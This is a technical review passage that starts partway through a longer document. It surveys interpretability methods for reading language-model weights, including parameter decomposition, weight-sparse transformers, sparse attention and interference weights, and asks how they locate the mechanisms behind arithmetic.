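$$(v_c\cdot x_i)\,(u_c^{h}\cdot u_{c'}^{h})\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

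Here $u^h$ is the section of a writing direction that belongs to head h. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so researchers can use it to find which pairs can interact without running the model. In a model that does addition, such a pair could make an answer digit's position attend to the digits in its column. In the model they studied, the researchers used the pairs to analyse simpler behaviours, such as attending to the previous token.

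The example closest to mathematics involves notation. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and VPD linked this prediction to 158 parts. Removing two of them, both in MLP down matrices, reduced the probability to 0.046. Other closing marks, such as ")", then became more likely than ">", so these two parts seem to help determine which closing mark the model predicts.

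Braun and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a part that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would write surprised faces. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit, but disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons, so the result doesn't show that most skills are as easy to edit.

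### Splitting larger models

VPD has not transferred easily to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For VPD's parts of the Qwen matrix, it chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

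Their own method, published in September 2026, scored 57%. It ties each weight part to a feature of the model's activations, and the part is active only when that feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of their matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. When the researchers removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature in Qwen, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. The same ratio for VPD was 0.9.

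The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. A transcoder that Cao and colleagues reinterpreted as a weight decomposition scored 60% on the Qwen matrix. They also did not train with parts removed in different combinations, as VPD does, because this had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. Their parts are easier to describe, but nothing in their training prevents the problem with A and B. The only whole model they have decomposed is GPT-2 small, where they traced how it works out which of two names comes next.

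*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), approximates a matrix as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that reads only a few entries of its input and writes only a few entries of its output. Fitting these matrices took less than 1% of the data that transcoders or VPD needed for the same accuracy, and the method worked on a matrix from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. In Yan and colleagues' tests, VPD in its original form could not match the other methods' accuracy on a single GPT-2 matrix.

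Errors accumulate when this method replaces every matrix. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose to 3.90, and bringing it down to 3.44 required retraining the non-zero entries. After retraining, the parts may no longer work exactly as the original weights did.

### Training a model to be simple

The alternative is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

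They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had nine connections. On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss.

One task required a form of counting, because the model had to close a list with one bracket or two depending on how deeply it was nested. In the circuit, one attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far, so it measures the density of brackets instead of their number. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 8 (0.125). A second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

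Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. It also mistook a flat list for a nested one when the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. These predictions are good evidence for the circuit because they were about how the complete model would behave on new inputs.

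Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the strongest models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model wrote, but this work is preliminary.

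### Can people describe single weights?

A small circuit explains what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across a model's usual range of text. They set an MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise such tokens, with the requirement that it match no more than half of all tokens.

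To check the description, the researchers restored the weight only where the program applied, and then only where it did not. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, for example, the description passes when the first restoration undoes at least 0.00075 of this increase and the second undoes at most 0.00025. The strictest version of the test required the description to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

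By that standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a good description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. These two models learned from different data, so a fairer comparison is between two models with the same design, both trained on simple stories. In that comparison, 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a good description in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights still lack a good description.

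In OpenAI's sparse model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The descriptions of these weights fall into groups such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so even a label like "detects numbers" can cover several weights with different roles. The test behind these descriptions shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and recognising two-digit numbers doesn't explain how a model adds them.

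### Readable but unfaithful circuits

A circuit can be easy to read and still give a false picture of the model. J. Drori, who trained the two story models, raised this objection in the title of a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by fixing everything else at its average value, and they acknowledge that this is not a perfect test of faithfulness. Removing only the circuit from the full model did badly damage performance on the task, which supports the circuit's faithfulness.

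Braun and colleagues showed in their own model how misleading such searches can be. For "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A search that switched off all other parts found a circuit of six parts, which gave "her" 0.895. One path in the circuit appeared to carry the information that a princess is female, and another appeared to respond to the verb. But when an adversary could switch the other parts on and off, the probability fell below 0.0005.

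A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. The smaller circuit had left out parts that affect competing predictions, which may be why it did better than the model it was meant to explain. Even with the 150 parts, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work on circuits has the same flaw. They tested VPD's parts but not OpenAI's sparse models, so it is uncertain how much the flaw affects the circuits in those models.

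### Two-digit addition with sparse attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied sparsity to addition, but to the links between tokens instead of the weights. Their attention layers have a gate for each pair of positions, which opens with probability

$$P(\text{open})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors. A closed gate blocks the link completely, and training penalises the expected number of open ones.

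Two transformers, one ordinary and one sparse, were trained on two-digit sums. Each had four layers with one head per layer. The ordinary one spread its attention across many tokens. In the sparse one, the first layer connected each answer digit to the two digits in its column, and the second layer fetched a carry only when there was one. The two heads in the hand-coded addition networks divide the work in a similar way.

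The evidence is attention patterns for a few sums, without accuracy figures or ablations. The patterns show where information travels, but not which weights add the digits or detect the carry. The method does work on larger models. Draye and colleagues used it to reduce the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to 0.44% of its attention links with only a small increase in loss.

### Why nobody has yet split up a pretrained model's arithmetic

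None of these studies reports a decomposition of the weights that a pretrained model uses for arithmetic. The closest result comes from a comparison task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. Yan and colleagues examined six of the parts that contributed most to the answer. Four were most active on text about numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two on syntax or names. These labels come from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and they don't explain how the model compares two years.

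Size is one obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues found the 28 addition neurons, has about 120 times as many parameters as the model that VPD decomposed. The smaller model may not be able to add at all. Braun and colleagues suspect that closing brackets is one of relatively few tasks simple enough for it to do well.

Sums are also rare in ordinary text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 completes a sum, and that losing the parts for addition raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then rises by only 0.00002, whereas randomly weakening VPD's unimportant parts raised it by 0.13. Training could therefore discard addition with almost no effect on the average loss. Decomposing the model on sums alone would avoid this and take less compute, but training could then write new computation into idle weights, as Christensen and Smith found.

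The known mechanisms don't match rank-one parts well either. A circle has two dimensions, so a part that handles one of Llama's circles would need a rank of at least two. VPD can group rank-one parts that tend to matter at the same token, but it misses groups whose parts work together at different tokens, as they must when attention brings two numbers together. If a model instead adds with hundreds of overlapping rules of thumb, there may be no small set of parts to find.

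Splitting the matrices would also leave the nonlinear step unexplained. A list of the parts in Llama's gate and up matrices doesn't show how multiplying the matrices' outputs turns 36 and 47 into 83. Braun and colleagues make the same point about their own diagrams, which show how strongly parts influence each other but can't be used to calculate the output.

Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to try a decomposition first, because researchers already know which neurons to expect there. A successful decomposition should find parts that write to the same circles as the 28 neurons, and removing those parts should make the model worse at both ordinary sums and calendar questions.

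## How do weight-level and circuit-level accounts fit together?

Studies of weights and studies of circuits both start from the same multiplication. When a weight matrix W multiplies a vector of activations x, each entry of the output is a sum over the inputs:

$$y_j=\sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i$$

Input i contributes $W_{ji}x_i$ to output j, where $W_{ji}$ is the weight and $x_i$ is the input's activation. The weight is the same on every prompt and sets how much each unit of activation contributes, while the product is the contribution on a particular prompt. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

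Later layers determine whether the contribution affects the answer. Let $g_j$ be the gradient at output j, which gives how fast the answer's score rises as $y_j$ increases. Setting the weight to zero then changes the score by about

$$-W_{ji}\,x_i\,g_j$$

The methods differ mainly in which of these three factors they use:

| Method | Weight | Activation | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in a circuit graph | With its sign | On one prompt | Only as far as the next feature |
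| Attribution patching | Not directly | Difference between two prompts | Gradient |
| MathNeuro | Absolute size | Norm over many tokens | Ignored |
| Curvature ranking (K-FAC) | Ignored | Average square | Average squared gradient |
| Map of weight changes | Change in training | Ignored | Ignored |

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built circuit graphs from features, the sparse units of a transcoder that replaces the model's MLP blocks. An edge's strength is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that connects it to the later feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already split connections this way, into an activation that depends on the prompt and a fixed product of weights.

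The methods can give different results for the same weight because of signs and averaging. For example, a weight of 0.5 might receive an activation of 4 on one token and −4 on another. Its contributions would be +2 and −2, which average to zero, but its MathNeuro score would be 0.5 × √32, or about 2.8.

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each part. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two prompts by the gradient. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and the model's prediction depends on it (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be unrepresentative.

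Neuron scores that leave out the gradient can perform poorly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring neurons, then tested whether groups of the top neurons accounted for the model's predictions. Groups chosen by activation alone covered 2.72% of the prompts, and multiplying the activation by the size of the neuron's output weights gave 2.74%. Groups with shuffled members did slightly better than both, and every score that used gradients did much better. MathNeuro also leaves out the gradient, although it has the advantage of comparing two kinds of text.

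Even when a method measures effects on the output, its results depend on which part of the output it measures. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that a model that has already written its solution can predict the final answer almost perfectly, so removing a head barely changes that prediction. In two 1.5-billion-parameter models, choosing which heads to prune by their effect on the final answer led to GSM8K scores 28 and 32 points lower than choosing them by their effect on the written solution.

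### How weights combine into circuits

The parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, so the connection between two parts is a product of their weights. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. If one neuron writes the direction d and a later neuron reads the direction e, the virtual weight between them at the same position is e·d.

Between positions, the connection passes through an attention head. If the first neuron has activation a at position j, its contribution to the second neuron's input at position i is

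$$a\,A_{ij}\;e^{\top}W_OW_V\,d$$

The output–value product $W_OW_V$ appears here directly. The query–key product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ enters through the scores $x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j$, which determine the attention share $A_{ij}$. In the hand-coded addition networks, the query–key product matches digits in the same column and the output–value product copies them. Heads in successive layers can also combine, because an earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values.

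Elhage and colleagues used the query–key and output–value products to predict mistakes by one-layer models that had attention but no MLP blocks. Suppose a head helps the model write both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query–key product links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its output–value product links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither product links "in" to "mind", so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

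A similar argument explains why addition takes several steps. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an ordinary neuron adds its inputs from the two numbers before applying a threshold. Its total input z therefore satisfies

$$z(1,4)+z(2,3)=z(1,3)+z(2,4)$$

If the neuron is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too, and no such neuron can respond to all sums of 5 and nothing else. Gated neurons like Llama's can avoid this limit because they multiply two totals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found intermediate features that respond to pairs of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. On 36 + 59, reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the path for the approximate size still worked.

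These graphs treat the attention shares as fixed numbers. They can show that information about a digit reached the equals sign, but not why the head attended to that digit, because they leave out the query–key weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

### Interference weights

Many of the connections found by multiplying out a model's virtual weights have no useful role, so its circuits can't simply be read from them. Individual neurons often serve several unrelated features, which makes their weights hard to interpret. Better features don't fully remove the difficulty, because a model has to fit more of them into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

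When a model represents three features in two dimensions, the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. The model doesn't need these connections, but it can't represent all three features without some overlap. If the features never occur together, the overlap does no harm, but it still appears in the weights as a sizeable connection. Researchers call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

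In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and answer scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

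In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an answer promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. It probably exists because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

The researchers measured two properties of virtual weights. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Effectiveness estimates how much the removal changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads from an input with activation a straight to the score of one token, their formula reduces to

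$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(wa)^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose a connection adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.00001. Its effectiveness is about 0.00005. A connection that adds only 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1. The "utions" connection is large but ineffective because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place.

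Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same share by size raised it much more. Some large weights were misleading, but the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text promoted parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful.

Even after filtering, the model was hard to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, which suggests more than 150 million in the full set. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still around eight million virtual weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description.

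The study did not look at arithmetic. Average effectiveness, like average curvature, can understate connections used only for sums. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. Most of the remaining connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku then made sense as steps in addition.

### From location to mechanism

Knowing which parts a model needs for addition does not tell us how they add. Different selection methods also disagree on how many parts the model needs. In Llama-3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the MLP neurons in each later layer, but *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) assigned an average of 60.3% of the neurons in the relevant layers to a circuit for one digit position.

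Nikankin and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest effect on the answer, whereas *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons that carry information about a digit position and checked that those neurons were enough to identify the pair of digits at that position. A neuron can carry this information even if the model doesn't use it to add. Both findings are compatible with the model adding either by rotation or by heuristics.

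The effects of single neurons can also be a poor guide to a group's effect. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution* tested 50 groups of 100 neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing solutions to GSM8K problems. Removing a whole group made the model's predictions worse in 45 cases, but the individual neurons' effects added up to an improvement in all 50. The single effects were too small to measure reliably, and rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data hardly agreed. This doesn't undermine Feucht and colleagues' finding of 28 addition neurons in Llama, because they removed the neurons as a group and tested the model on short sums, where the effect was very large.

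### Where to edit

The layer where information appears in a model's activations may not be the best layer to edit to change that information. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the layers in GPT-J that mattered most for recalling a fact, then edited the MLP weights in different layers to change the fact. The patching results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

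Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Weight Patching*. They compared base Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions, such as writing only in capital letters. They copied either the activation or the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the trained model into the base model, and measured how far this restored the internal state associated with following the instruction.

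For the capital-letters instruction, copying activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The heads seem to pass on a signal that earlier neurons produce.

Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a mathematical skill. Cheng and colleagues saw the choice between plus and minus arrive in certain layers of Llama. If mathematics works similarly, those layers may only pass the choice on, and the weights that determine it may be in earlier layers.

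### Different weights, same function

A model's behaviour does not determine its individual weights. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the behaviour unchanged, provided the normalisation weights have first been merged into the neighbouring matrices. Suppose that a neuron reads a two-dimensional stream with weights (2, 1), and the stream contains (3, 4). One particular rotation turns the weights into (2, −1) and the stream into (5, 0):

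| | First contribution | Second contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 10 |
| After the rotation | 2 × 5 = 10 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 10 |

The neuron receives the same total, but its second weight's contribution falls from 40% to zero. MathNeuro's scores would change in the same way, so the weights it selects depend partly on how the model happens to arrange its residual stream.

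Other descriptions still hold after the rotation. The virtual weight between two neurons and the neurons' activations stay the same, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. K-FAC's directions rotate with the matrix, so the curvature edit would produce an equivalent model. Claims about neurons, products of matrices or directions are therefore safer than claims about individual weights.

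### What each method has found

| | Calculation | Choosing steps |
|---|---|---|
| MathNeuro | Removing the selected weights, found in all layers, ruins GSM8K scores | No separate measurement |
| Loss curvature | Removing flat directions damages arithmetic in OLMo-2 7B | Logic mostly survives, and so does setting up a problem in the published example |
| Weight changes in RLVR | No test of known arithmetic neurons | Very small changes can be enough, perhaps because the model already has the skills |
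| Circuits | A small share of MLP neurons combines the numbers | Traced only in problems of one or two steps |
| Overall | Conflict over how concentrated it is | Agreement that it can survive when calculation fails, but silence about long solutions |

The agreement is fairly strong because it comes from different models and unrelated methods. The conflict is partly due to differences in the tasks. Circuit studies mostly used bare sums with one-token answers, while MathNeuro used whole word problems, which also require reading, planning and writing.

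Studies disagree more directly about whether any parts of a model are specific to reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution* ranked neurons by their importance for reasoning minus their importance for comparable text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% raised the error on written solutions by 0.42, while removing the top 1% ranked without the subtraction raised it by 0.70. The study concludes that the parts specific to reasoning are largely the generally important ones. But the experiment did not measure damage to other abilities, which MathNeuro's filter reduced.

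Two studies connect changes during training to circuits. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits as models learned three mathematical tasks. Connections changed at two to three times the rate of the parts they connect, so training seems to have mostly rewired existing parts.

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) trained 32 versions of a model on two-digit arithmetic, each with a LoRA adapter on a different attention layer. After training, the late-layer MLP neurons that were important for the answer were more active. The adapters had changed only attention, so a map of the weight changes would not have shown these neurons.

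### Do the methods select the same weights?

No published study seems to have checked whether the known addition neurons contain the weights that MathNeuro selects. Existing studies compare tasks, using one method at a time. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 entries of an MLP block's output in GPT-J by their effect on the answer. The top 400 entries for sums written in digits and the top 400 for sums written in words overlapped by 50%. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was 9–10%, about what would be expected by chance. This is good evidence that arithmetic and factual recall use different parts of the output. However, these entries would change if the residual stream were rotated, unlike the hidden neurons in other studies.

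Researchers could make the missing comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, where both the 28 addition neurons and MathNeuro's effects are known. Each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, so the 28 neurons have about 344,000 weights.

Judging by its formula, MathNeuro could overlook many addition neurons. In the gate and up matrices, a weight's score depends on its size and on an entry of the residual stream that every neuron in the block shares, but not on whether the neuron itself is active. The score includes the neuron's own activation only in the down matrix, where the norm over all tokens favours neurons that are active often. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in 100 has the same norm as one with an activation of 0.5 on every token. An addition neuron could therefore be essential at the few tokens that complete a sum without its weights getting unusually high scores.

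Counting shared weights would not settle the question by itself, since MathNeuro might select weights that support addition indirectly. Researchers could also remove the weights MathNeuro selected, except those in the 28 neurons, then separately test whether the model can do bare sums and whether it can set up word problems. If the model could still add but could no longer set up the problems, the two methods would have found different parts of mathematical ability.
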